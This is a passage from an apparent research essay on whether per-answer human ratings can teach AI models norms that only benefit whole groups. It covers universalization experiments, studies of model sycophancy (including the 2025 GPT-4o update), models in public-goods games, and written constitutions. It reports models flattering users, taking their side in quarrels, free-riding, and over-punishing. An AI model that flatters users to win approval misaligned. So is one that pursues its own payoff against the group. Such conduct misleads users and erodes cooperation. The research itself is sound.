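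In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals rather than make them. Those who expected to make proposals to the AI later had a selfish reason to accept low offers, because doing so would earn them more right away and teach the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation.

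These experiments are good evidence that people respond to more than what an output does for them. A participant who gave up a few cents so that an AI would treat strangers fairly was making a small contribution to a public good. Participants' exact reasons are unknown. They may have hoped that others would do the same for them, or they may have been generous because so little money was at stake. The researchers also didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it. The picture of a webcam, which the control group never saw, may have made some people feel watched. Participants kept rejecting offers after the training had ended, which suggests they were acting out of habit at least as much as following a plan.

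Whatever their motive, they defended a familiar norm. People can see that a $9–$1 split is unfair without predicting how a whole society will behave. The 2025 results suggest that people did not look far ahead even when their own earnings depended on it, so they would probably be no better at foreseeing what a norm does for a large group.

People also don't always behave better when they know a system will learn from them. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

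### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

People can also work out a rule for themselves through universalization, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Someone may condemn picking flowers in a public park for this reason, even while admitting that one bunch makes no difference. The words "felt free" matter because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and most people don't want to.

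Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this idea into a formula. The chance that someone finds an act acceptable is

$$P(\text{acceptable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tau\left(U(0)-U(n)\right)+\beta}}$$

where $U(0)$ measures how well things go if nobody does it, and $U(n)$ measures how well they go if all $n$ people who would like to do it go ahead. The number $\tau$ sets how much that difference matters, and $\beta$ allows for a general leaning toward approval or disapproval. The formula has the same logistic shape as the one for ratings in RLHF, but it compares two possible states of a community instead of two answers.

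Levine and colleagues tested the formula on threshold problems, in which an act does no harm until too many people do it. In their main story, 20 people are fishing in a lake on holiday when a powerful new hook comes on the market. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. One of them, John, wants to use the hook and knows that none of the others will, so his using it would do no harm.

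In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish, and 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook. In another, all the others would like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish, and only 44% found it acceptable, although John's hook would still do no damage.

Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a norm against the hook. A second experiment therefore had the others commit to traditional fishing in every case and changed only the hook's effect on the fish. When the hook could never harm the fish population, 93% of participants accepted John's plan, compared with 51% when the population would collapse if more than five people used the hook.

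People cared about more than John's own interests. In another version, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. Losing the fish would hurt the fishermen but not John. 71% approved of him using the oil when nobody else wanted it, compared with 42% when everyone did.

Even some children seem to reason this way. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to approve when nobody else wanted a rock than when others did. Most of those who heard both versions gave the same answer each time, but 26 changed their answer as universalization predicts, and 11 changed it the other way.

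These results are perhaps the strongest reply to the third premise, because participants used one person's harmless act to judge what a whole community could permit. Levine and colleagues point out that universalization can produce rules like those that emerge from bargaining or cultural evolution, but much faster, since it happens in one person's mind. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on how people reason about agreements, compares universalization to working out what everyone could agree to.

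But only a minority of people did this. When 350 people judged the fishing story with six different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always approved, 18% always disapproved, and 27% changed their answers, mostly where the number crossed the threshold. The earlier experiments suggest the minority is about a third. These figures exclude the many participants who failed questions about the story, including about 40% in each of the first two fishing experiments.

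A minority can still affect training, depending on how the developer combines the ratings. In the second experiment, 93% of people accepted John's plan when the hook was safe and 51% did when it was dangerous. A majority vote would treat the two hooks the same, but a reward model trained on every answer would distinguish them. If we treat each answer as a choice between using the hook and leaving it alone, the model would score using the safe hook about 2.6 points above leaving it alone, and using the dangerous one only 0.04 points above.

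It is less clear that people would universalize about the reference letters. Each inflated letter harms the applicants as a group more than it helps one of them. Levine and colleagues call this an aggregation problem and give littering as an example. Someone who added up the effects of one letter would condemn it without imagining what would happen if everyone inflated letters. The researchers leave open whether people also universalize in such cases. If employers' trust collapsed only once 600 letters were inflated, the letters would be a threshold problem, and universalization would give a reason to condemn even the first one.

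Participants also learned almost everything they needed to know from the fishing stories, including how many people wanted the hook and how many could use it before the fish died out. The voters in Valencia had to predict what other people would do, and they often predicted wrongly. Universalization works even less well when nobody knows what a norm is for. An Awá villager who asked what would happen if every man carried long arrows with bright feathers might reasonably answer that nothing would happen.

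### Asking what other people consider appropriate

A developer who wants to find out which norms a group has can ask about them directly. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a widely used method for this in 2013. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn extra money if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating among the other participants.

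The payment gives people a reason to report the answer they expect from others instead of their own opinion. Suppose someone thinks it is fine to keep all the money in a division game but expects most people to call it very inappropriate. Giving their own opinion would probably lose them the bonus, so they do better to answer "very inappropriate". The method therefore comes close to measuring what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, and could detect a norm of wearing the veil even among women who dislike it.

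In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the method to study what people expect of language models. They recruited 2,658 people from representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States. In the British experiment, participants rated 11 ways of dividing £10 with someone who had no say. Half of them read that a person had chosen the division, and the other half read that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf.

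Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when a model made them. The gap was largest when the other person received £4, at about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. People apparently apply the same norm to models but judge them more strictly, especially when the model favours the person it is acting for.

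The American experiment used the ultimatum game and asked when it was appropriate to reject an offer. Participants thought it about as appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer as for a human to reject it. People therefore do not seem to object to a model punishing unfairness on someone's behalf, which bears on whether models could take over some norm enforcement. Participants found it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money when a model made the offer than when a human did. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model being too generous with its user's money.

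People may cooperate less with AI than these ratings suggest. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people in five games made choices that led to lower payoffs when they dealt with an AI instead of a human. A norm that sustains cooperation among people may therefore sustain less of it when one party is a model, even if the model follows the norm perfectly.

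Norm elicitation's main strength is that it rewards people for predicting the common answer, but this means that if everybody misjudges what the others think, it records the shared mistake and pays them for it. It also does not distinguish useful norms from harmful ones. Members of a Maine harbour gang would readily agree that it is appropriate to cut an intruder's lines, but their agreement would not establish how this affects fishing along the whole coast.

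### A car for other people

People can also sincerely hold a norm without wanting it to apply to them. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys in the United States about situations in which a self-driving car must kill either pedestrians or its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

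The surveys then asked what people would want for themselves. In one, 267 participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy for themselves. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

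These answers concern imaginary accidents and date from 2015, when few people had ever ridden in a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions might change. But the pattern is typical of a public good. Everyone is safer if other people's cars minimize deaths, but each buyer would like their own car to be an exception. A developer who trained a car on third-party moral judgments would therefore get a different kind of car from one who trained it on buyers' choices.

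With the reference letters, selfish applicants chose honesty once they could vote on a rule for everyone. Considering a general rule doesn't seem to have the same effect with cars. When 376 people considered making self-sacrifice a legal requirement, average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every case, even when a car could save ten lives. Support may have been low partly because people imagined themselves as the passenger, who gains nothing from the rule in that accident, as respondents did in the survey on whether they would buy cars regulated this way. Someone who might equally be any of the eleven people involved would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying with the rule and a 10 in 11 chance without it.

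Opposition to the rule may have been justified. In that survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without the rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could prevent up to 90% of traffic accidents. Suppose they would prevent 900 of 1,000 deaths a year, and programming them to sacrifice passengers would prevent another 10. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 90 years to make up for the lives lost. The 76% who approved of self-sacrifice were asked about a single accident, so their answers don't show how many people would buy the car.

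### When one model answers everyone

The third premise is therefore wrong about many familiar norms. It is more plausible for situations people's norms did not develop to handle, such as one model giving the same advice to a very large number of people.

Imagine that 1,000 drivers sit in traffic every morning, and a nearby side street can take 200 cars before it jams. When drivers tell friends about the side street, a few more cars use it and the friends get to work sooner. People rightly regard such tips as kind. But if all 1,000 drivers ask the same model for a quicker route and take the side street it suggests, the street jams and its residents can't get out.

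A rater who sees one of these answers finds a true tip that is helpful by any ordinary standard. Participants in a norm-elicitation task would probably agree that it was very appropriate, because people see tips between friends that way. A rater who wanted to teach the model good habits might well reward it for being helpful.

Universalization could reveal the problem, but the rater would need to know both that the street can take 200 cars and that 1,000 drivers will ask. The developer may be able to count the requests, but the rater usually sees only one. If raters knew both numbers, more might object than in the fishing experiments. Many people who approved of John's hook may have done so because nobody else was going to use one, and that reason would not apply to advice the model gives to all 1,000 drivers.

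## Evidence from trained language models

In the traffic example, a rater can't tell how many drivers will get the same tip. If such gaps in raters' knowledge matter, they should affect how models behave after training. Researchers have studied that behaviour mostly in advice about personal quarrels and in games that models play with copies of themselves.

### Flattery after a quarrel

The closest test so far concerns apologies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

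- 3,027 general requests for advice. Human respondents endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these acts.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

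Overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or sided with the crowd against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. This table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales.

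| Measure | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no clear difference to their views of the quarrel.

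The experiments had no neutral reply, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery discouraging apologies and how much from criticism encouraging them. Either way, a developer who trained a model on these participants' ratings would reward the replies that led to fewer apologies.

It's less clear that different raters would have done better. The Reddit verdicts came from third parties judging the writer's conduct, while the participants judged a reply, so the experiments don't separate the effect of who judges from the effect of what they judge. Participants in the imagined quarrels had no real stake either, yet they preferred the flattering reply at least as strongly as people discussing their own quarrels did. Perhaps seeing the quarrel from the writer's side was enough to produce this preference,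 or perhaps people judge replies by a different standard than conduct. Researchers could test this by showing strangers the same two replies and asking which is better.

The crowd's verdicts are the more interesting part of the result for the argument about group-level functions. Thousands of strangers read one quarrel at a time, knew nothing about how apologies affect a whole community, and still upheld the norm. This counts against the claim that judgments of single cases miss norms in general. The study supports a narrower claim much better, that first-party ratings weaken a norm when following it is unpleasant for the user. Cheng and colleagues also didn't measure anything about groups. The person who doesn't get an apology is one identifiable friend or relative, unlike the thousand applicants who each lose 0.02 points to an inflated letter.

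*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several follow-up studies. In one, flattering models made users' real social interactions seem worse to them over time. In another, warning labels changed how people saw the model but did not reliably change its influence on them. In a third, training models to sound warm made them more flattering as a side effect.

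### The GPT-4o update

Cheng and colleagues studied finished models, so they could not show that ratings had caused the flattery. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, comes closer to showing this. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's replies flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

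Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation of the update. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and it concluded that its changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. It had said earlier that it focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who noted that this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward of this kind and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

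*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release, although nobody had explicitly told them to look for flattery. OpenAI released it anyway because ordinary users had responded well in A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare their reactions.

A thumbs-up is a first-party rating of a single reply, so the episode supports the same narrow claim as the experiments. It also suggests that people may judge a single reply differently from a model's general manner. Users had rewarded the flattery one reply at a time, but after a few days with the new model many complained about its manner in general, though these may not have been the same users. The evidence is only a company's diagnosis of one update that changed several things at once. A controlled comparison would have trained the same update with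 and without the thumbs data.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Newer models still flatter users, but at very different rates. *FIGS* (September 2026) scores longer conversations and separates flattery from deserved validation. Gemini 3.8 Flash received the worst score for flattery in 21% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 13%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 8% and GPT-6 Astra in 3%. A prompt that stressed facts nearly eliminated the worst scores for all four, but it also made models withhold deserved validation more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of withholding it rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

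Progress in other abilities has not automatically reduced flattery. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview had almost identical average flattery scores, 1.43 and 1.42, although 3.0 Pro Preview is far better at reasoning. A single direct instruction made much more difference, cutting the average from 2.21 to 1.16. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that recent models almost never failed older tests, including tests of whether a model retracts an answer when a user objects. But on a sample of only ten requests for personal advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people.

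If one sentence in a prompt can remove most of the flattery, the models must also have learned how to disagree with users. Training seems to have changed which behaviour they show by default. The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem, at least for a norm they know about and can test.

### Contributing and punishing

Researchers can use a public-goods game to measure how well a group of models does as a whole, because each player's earnings depend on everyone's conduct. Advice about a quarrel, by contrast, affects a few people at a time.

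Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and members of the group with sanctions could reward as well as punish each other. The researchers ran the models between January and March 2025. Some of their results follow, with those of the original human players for comparison.

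| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every model relied more on rewards than on punishment, whereas people did the opposite. But the last column is a ratio and doesn't tell us how much the models punished. We can work that out from their earnings. A player gets 40 tokens for doing nothing, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. Each token spent on punishment removes four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Rewards cost the giver exactly what the receiver gains, so they cancel out. With an average contribution of $c$ and average spending on punishment of $n$, a player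 therefore earns

$$40+0.6c-4n$$

In a single run of 15 rounds, copies of GPT-4o earned 48.07 tokens per round, which implies that they hardly ever punished, each spending only about 0.04 tokens on it. Copies of o3-mini earned 36.95, which implies that each spent about 2.6 tokens on punishment. The o3-mini copies would have been better off if nobody had contributed or punished at all.

Other studies removed the option to reward. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in the game that Herrmann and colleagues used. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any size, and final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.3 tokens lower with it than without it. In the human experiments that Teo cites for comparison, punishment raised them from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

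One reason is that punishment was less necessary for the models. Without it, people's contributions usually fall toward zero, but the models still gave between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model gave only 8 tokens without punishment and 7.5 with it. Three of the six model sizes also punished the wrong players, giving more punishment to high contributors than to low contributors. Revenge explains much of this behaviour among people, but the models showed almost no tendency to punish more after being punished. Teo's software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models probably punished more than was recorded.

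In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 open models through several classic experiments in August 2026. Players bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, and they fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

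In Liu, Dai and colleagues' *Outraged AI* (2025), an observer saw how one player had divided 30 points with another, and could give up up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than the 1,017 human participants did, and the number of points they had to give up affected their decisions less. People punished more as the division became more unequal, but the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14.

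| Study | Could players reward? | Amount of punishment | Effect on contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yes | Almost none to 2.6 tokens per round, depending on the model | Unclear, because players chose their group |
| Teo | No | At least some in most sizes | Slightly lower at every size |
| Bin Tareaf | No | Some in nearly all runs of most models | Lower in four of nine models |
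| *Outraged AI* | No | More than humans | None possible, because the game had one round |

These results conflict less than they appear to. DeepSeek-V3 took part in both the first study and the last. It nearly always preferred to reward when that was an option, and it punished more readily than people when the only alternative was to accept an unfair division. The one-round game also carried no risk of retaliation. Models therefore have something like a disposition to punish unfairness, but how they act on it depends heavily on the options they have.

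The models mostly lack the later half of the human pattern, in which punished players reform and the group earns more. Punishment serves its group-level function through these later effects. An onlooker who saw a model punish someone for a 16–14 split might even rate the model as more principled than a person, though a group of such models could do badly.

### Expectations and reasoning

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) looked for norms in Bicchieri's sense, which require expectations as well as behaviour. In their September study, 12 copies of a small model played 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, every player stated which contribution was typical and which was socially acceptable. The answers became more alike over time, though players agreed less about what was acceptable than about what was typical. Players that had given less than they called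 acceptable tended to give more in the next round.

Merely asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10 in all four models. The players saw their previous answers before choosing again, so the questions may have worked as reminders. The prompts also assigned each player a degree of cooperativeness and told it to consider what the group seemed to expect. The study therefore shows that small models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini, can follow a norm when a prompt draws attention to it, but not that they would do so without such a prompt.

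Low contributors also got worse ratings from their groups, which reduced their chances of choosing partners later. This social pressure had only a small effect on how much they gave next, while discussion before each round had a much larger effect.

Reasoning seems to reduce cooperation in many cases. In the experiment with sanctions, o1-mini gave nothing so often that its groups collapsed, and some of its explanations mentioned that free riding would earn it more. Teo cites *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), in which Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado similarly found that reasoning models free-ride more in public-goods games. In Bin Tareaf's tests, telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points in a repeated two-player game.

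But the pattern is not uniform. In *Outraged AI*, the two reasoning models were more sensitive to the cost of punishment than the other two models, and were closer to people in this respect. In the experiment with sanctions, o3-mini at its medium setting always gave more than five tokens.

If training for reasoning does make models more selfish, this would be a different problem from the one in the argument about rater feedback. Such training often uses computer-checked answers instead of ratings, so a model could learn to solve games by calculating its own payoff without any rater overlooking a norm.

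### Which stage of training matters

A more direct approach is to test the same model at several points in its training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coopshift* for seven families of open models. They compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version trained on example answers and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds.

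In the public-goods game with the usual return of 0.4 per token, base models contributed 57% of the time when they could see the previous 40 rounds. This fell to 34% after training on examples and to 31% after the final training stage. Most of the drop, about 23 of 26 percentage points, therefore came before any training on preferences.

Showing models 40 past rounds instead of two also lowered cooperation more after training. The drop was about one percentage point in base models, eight after training on examples and 11 after the last stage. The paper suggests that when a model stops cooperating after a bad round, its partners have a reason to stop too, and neither side starts again.

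In a single public-goods round, models that had completed the last training stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the versions trained on examples, but this lead disappeared in repeated play. A developer who tested only single decisions would therefore conclude that the last stage had made models more cooperative. The argument predicts this kind of difference between one act and a lasting practice, but the difference varied a great deal among the seven model families.

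There are several reasons not to blame ratings for these changes. The last stage differed from family to family, and one family specialized in mathematics. The example answers may include text by other models that had themselves learned from ratings, so the earlier stage is not free of their influence either. The base models' 57% may not reflect cooperation at all, since a model that chose at random would contribute half the time. Their contributions barely changed when the return on each token doubled, which fits that explanation. (They cooperated more in some other games, so they can't have chosen entirely at random.)

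Teo found the opposite in shorter games, where the versions of Qwen 2.5 trained to follow instructions started higher than the base versions and stayed higher over ten rounds. The studies used different models, game lengths and ways of prompting the base models, any of which might explain the conflict.

### What else could explain the results

Models may have read about these games, since thousands of articles describe the ultimatum game and the usual human reactions to it. To test for this, Bin Tareaf changed the game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. A player who wants points should then reject everything below 40. Only one model did so, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as though it were following the human habit of rejecting less than about a third.

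Small changes in a prompt can also matter more than the differences between studies. In Bin Tareaf's tests, reversing the order of two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In *Outraged AI*, models punished more when the researchers asked them to report emotions. Some prompts tell the model to be selfish. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) includes the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." A model that free-rides after reading this may just be following instructions, which raters usually reward.

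Results also depend on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across 38 games and, as Teo summarizes it, found that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. The game studies described above also used older or much smaller models than the September test of flattery did, so their results may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

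Finally, the games differ greatly from the training tasks. Raters compare answers to questions about recipes, code and quarrels, and seldom compare a contribution of 8 tokens with one of 12, so any effect of their ratings on how models play has to carry over from those other tasks. Models also mostly play the games against copies of themselves, while in ordinary use they advise people who respond in their own ways.

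None of these studies isolates the effect of individual ratings. The GPT-4o episode involved such ratings but had no control group. *Coopshift* separated the stages of training but not the kinds of feedback within them. Teo compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, but did not separate the steps of that training. The other game studies tested only finished models.

### An experiment that would isolate the ratings

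Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran part of such an experiment. They trained four families of models on simulated reactions from everyone affected by a user's quarrel, and rejected an answer if any of these people would find it unacceptable. On Reddit posts where readers had blamed the writer, the trained version of Qwen3-8B took the writer's side 34% of the time, down from 75%. When given both sides' accounts of the same quarrel, it cleared both people of blame in 27% of cases, down from 63%. This shows that changing the feedback can change how a model treats third parties. But the feedback didn't come from real third parties, and the researchers didn't measure the effects on any group that used the model.

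A decisive experiment would teach one base model to follow instructions with one set of examples, then train copies of it on different feedback. Every copy would learn from the same requests and the same pairs of answers, with the same limit on how far it could move from the original, so that only the source of the feedback differed.

| Feedback | How each comparison works |
|---|---|
| First-party ratings | The person who made the request picks the answer they prefer |
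| Third-party ratings | A stranger picks the better answer |
| Judgments of rules | A stranger picks the way the model should answer every request of this kind |
| Group outcomes | Groups use models that answer in one way or the other, and the better-off groups decide |

The researchers would then give the trained models to new groups of people and compare how well the groups did. The test could be a small labour market. In each round, referees learn how able the applicants are, a model helps the referees write letters, and employers decide whom to hire for which job. Good matches earn more for everyone. If the letters become inflated, employers learn to ignore them and make worse matches. The main measure would be the total earnings of referees, applicants and employers, regardless of what they thought of the model.

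The market would have to run for many rounds, because trust takes time to collapse and to recover. Only one referee would use the model in some groups, and all of them would in others. If the harm appears only when everyone uses it, that would be direct evidence of a problem that can't be seen in any single letter.

This experiment would need many people because it compares groups rather than individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two kinds of feedback, researchers would need about 64 groups for each. With four kinds of feedback and eight people per group, that makes 2,048 people. An experiment that large is possible, since the punishment experiment by Alsobay and colleagues had 7,100. The researchers should also train several models on each kind of feedback, since two training runs on the same data can turn out differently by chance.

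If groups did badly only with the model trained on first-party ratings, the problem would be who judges, and third-party raters would solve it. If judgments of rules worked better than third-party ratings, what people judge would matter too. If only the model trained on group outcomes did well, people would be failing, as the voters in Valencia did, to foresee the effects of a rule even when asked about it directly. Comparing these models with a copy given no further training would show whether ratings had damaged honesty or only failed to improve it.

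Raters already have a norm against lying in a reference, so the test should include an unfamiliar problem, such as the side street that jams after 200 cars. It should also include a rule that helps nobody, such as one that requires people to throw 12 tokens into a river. Third-party raters used to that rule might teach it to a model as faithfully as they taught honesty, while training on group outcomes should remove it.

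## Ways to bring group-level effects into training

A developer who wants a model to keep norms with group-level functions can change what people judge, who judges, or what the training signal measures. The developer can also leave the norm to an institution outside the model. The experiment outlined above would compare some of these options directly. Without that experiment, the evidence comes from developers' documents, simulations and a few trials with people.

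### Judging a rule instead of an answer

Selfish applicants chose honest reference letters once they could compare rules instead of individual letters. A developer can bring such judgments about rules into training by writing the rules down. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to revise its answers and to decide which of two answers is better. Those decisions replace some of the human ratings. If the people who wrote the principles worked out what a norm does for a group, nobody has to work it out while reading a single answer.

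Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*. They point out that many people send Claude the same message, so its decisions about how to respond "are more like policies than individual choices". They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending a message and look for the best response to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

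A little algebra shows what this exercise can detect. Suppose $n$ people send a message, a share $q$ of them would use the answer to do harm $h$, and each of the others would gain a benefit $b$. Answering them all does more good than harm if

$$n\big[(1-q)\,b-q\,h\big]>0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad (1-q)\,b>q\,h$$

The number of senders doesn't affect the result. If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, the harm must be less than 999 times the benefit for answering to be worthwhile, whether 1,000 people ask or a million. The exercise therefore helps when a model doesn't know who is asking, but it helps less when the effect of an answer depends on how many people act on it. In the traffic example, all 1,000 drivers mean well, and the benefit of the side street disappears once more than 200 of them take it. To foresee this, Claude would have to imagine all the drivers acting on its advice at the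 same time, as well as who they are.

Askell and colleagues note that many people approve of white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, but they want Claude to avoid even these. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a seemingly kind lie in one conversation could severely damage trust in Claude later. This is a group-level argument for a stricter standard of honesty than many raters would apply. They also want Claude to be careful about pressing its own views, because the same nudge in a great many conversations could make people's opinions more alike.

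OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives wider society a smaller role. Davidson and MacAskill (2026) report in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that the version current in March 2026 explicitly prohibited the assistant from treating benefit to society as a goal of its own. The assistant could assume by default that users weakly favour human flourishing, but this assumption was easy to override. A model that followed these rules could still refuse to cause harm, but it would presumably need a specific instruction to protect a practice such as honest references for society's sake.

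A written principle has an effect only if training makes the model follow it. The flattery tests described earlier give some reason for optimism, although one prompt against flattery also made models withhold deserved praise. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Davidson and MacAskill say the relationship between such documents and models' behaviour is unclear, and in their experience models show more concern for society than the documents would suggest.

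### The reference letters under a written rule

Anthropic's honesty principles cover only Claude's own sincere assertions, so they would not settle the case of the reference letters. The referee signs the letter, so a request to inflate it seems to fall under the principles on avoiding harm. Under those principles, Claude should consider how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it would happen anyway. An inflated letter harms a thousand people, but each by only 0.02 points, and the referee could easily write it without help, so reasonable readers could disagree about whether Claude should help.

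A more specific rule would remove the doubt. If the developer decides that the model should never praise an applicant beyond what the referee believes, a person or another model comparing two drafts only has to check them against the referee's notes.

The developer still needs a reason to adopt the rule, and whether it has one may depend on how many of the 1,000 letters its model writes. The table shows what happens if the model inflates all of its letters, compared with inflating none.

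| Letters the model writes | Effect on each of its own applicants | Effect on each other applicant | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +8 | −2 | −1,000 |
| 300 | +4 | −6 | −3,000 |
| 600 | −2 | −12 | −6,000 |
| 1,000 | −10 | – | −10,000 |

Inflation is bad for applicants as a whole in every row. But a developer that considers only the applicants its own model serves would adopt the honesty rule only if the model wrote more than half the letters. So when several developers share the market, judging a whole policy is not enough to protect the norm. Developers must also count the applicants their own models don't serve, or agree on the rule together.

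Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They make an exception where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. The recommendation letters meet both conditions. The harm isn't visible in any single conversation, and if the model inflated letters for especially deserving applicants, referees would soon describe every applicant as especially deserving.

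Anthropic says it gives Claude more specific guidelines because it can see patterns and consequences "that individual conversations may not reveal". This is the strongest reason for a developer to write rules for group-level effects such as the traffic jam.

Whoever writes the rule must still predict how people will respond to it, which the voters in Valencia often failed to do. A company's staff know more about their model than those voters knew about each other, but they can make the same kind of mistake, and their rule will apply to every user at once.

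### Groups that deliberate

A developer could instead ask a group to discuss what a model should do. Pooled ratings record what each person thinks but not why, so a rater who knows something important can't tell the others. Suppose one person in ten knows that employers discount inflated letters. If five randomly chosen people vote separately, the chance that most of them know this is below 1%. If they talk first, and one informed person is enough to persuade the rest, the group has a 41% chance of getting it right, or 72% with 12 people. These figures are optimistic because a confident person who is wrong can also persuade a group.

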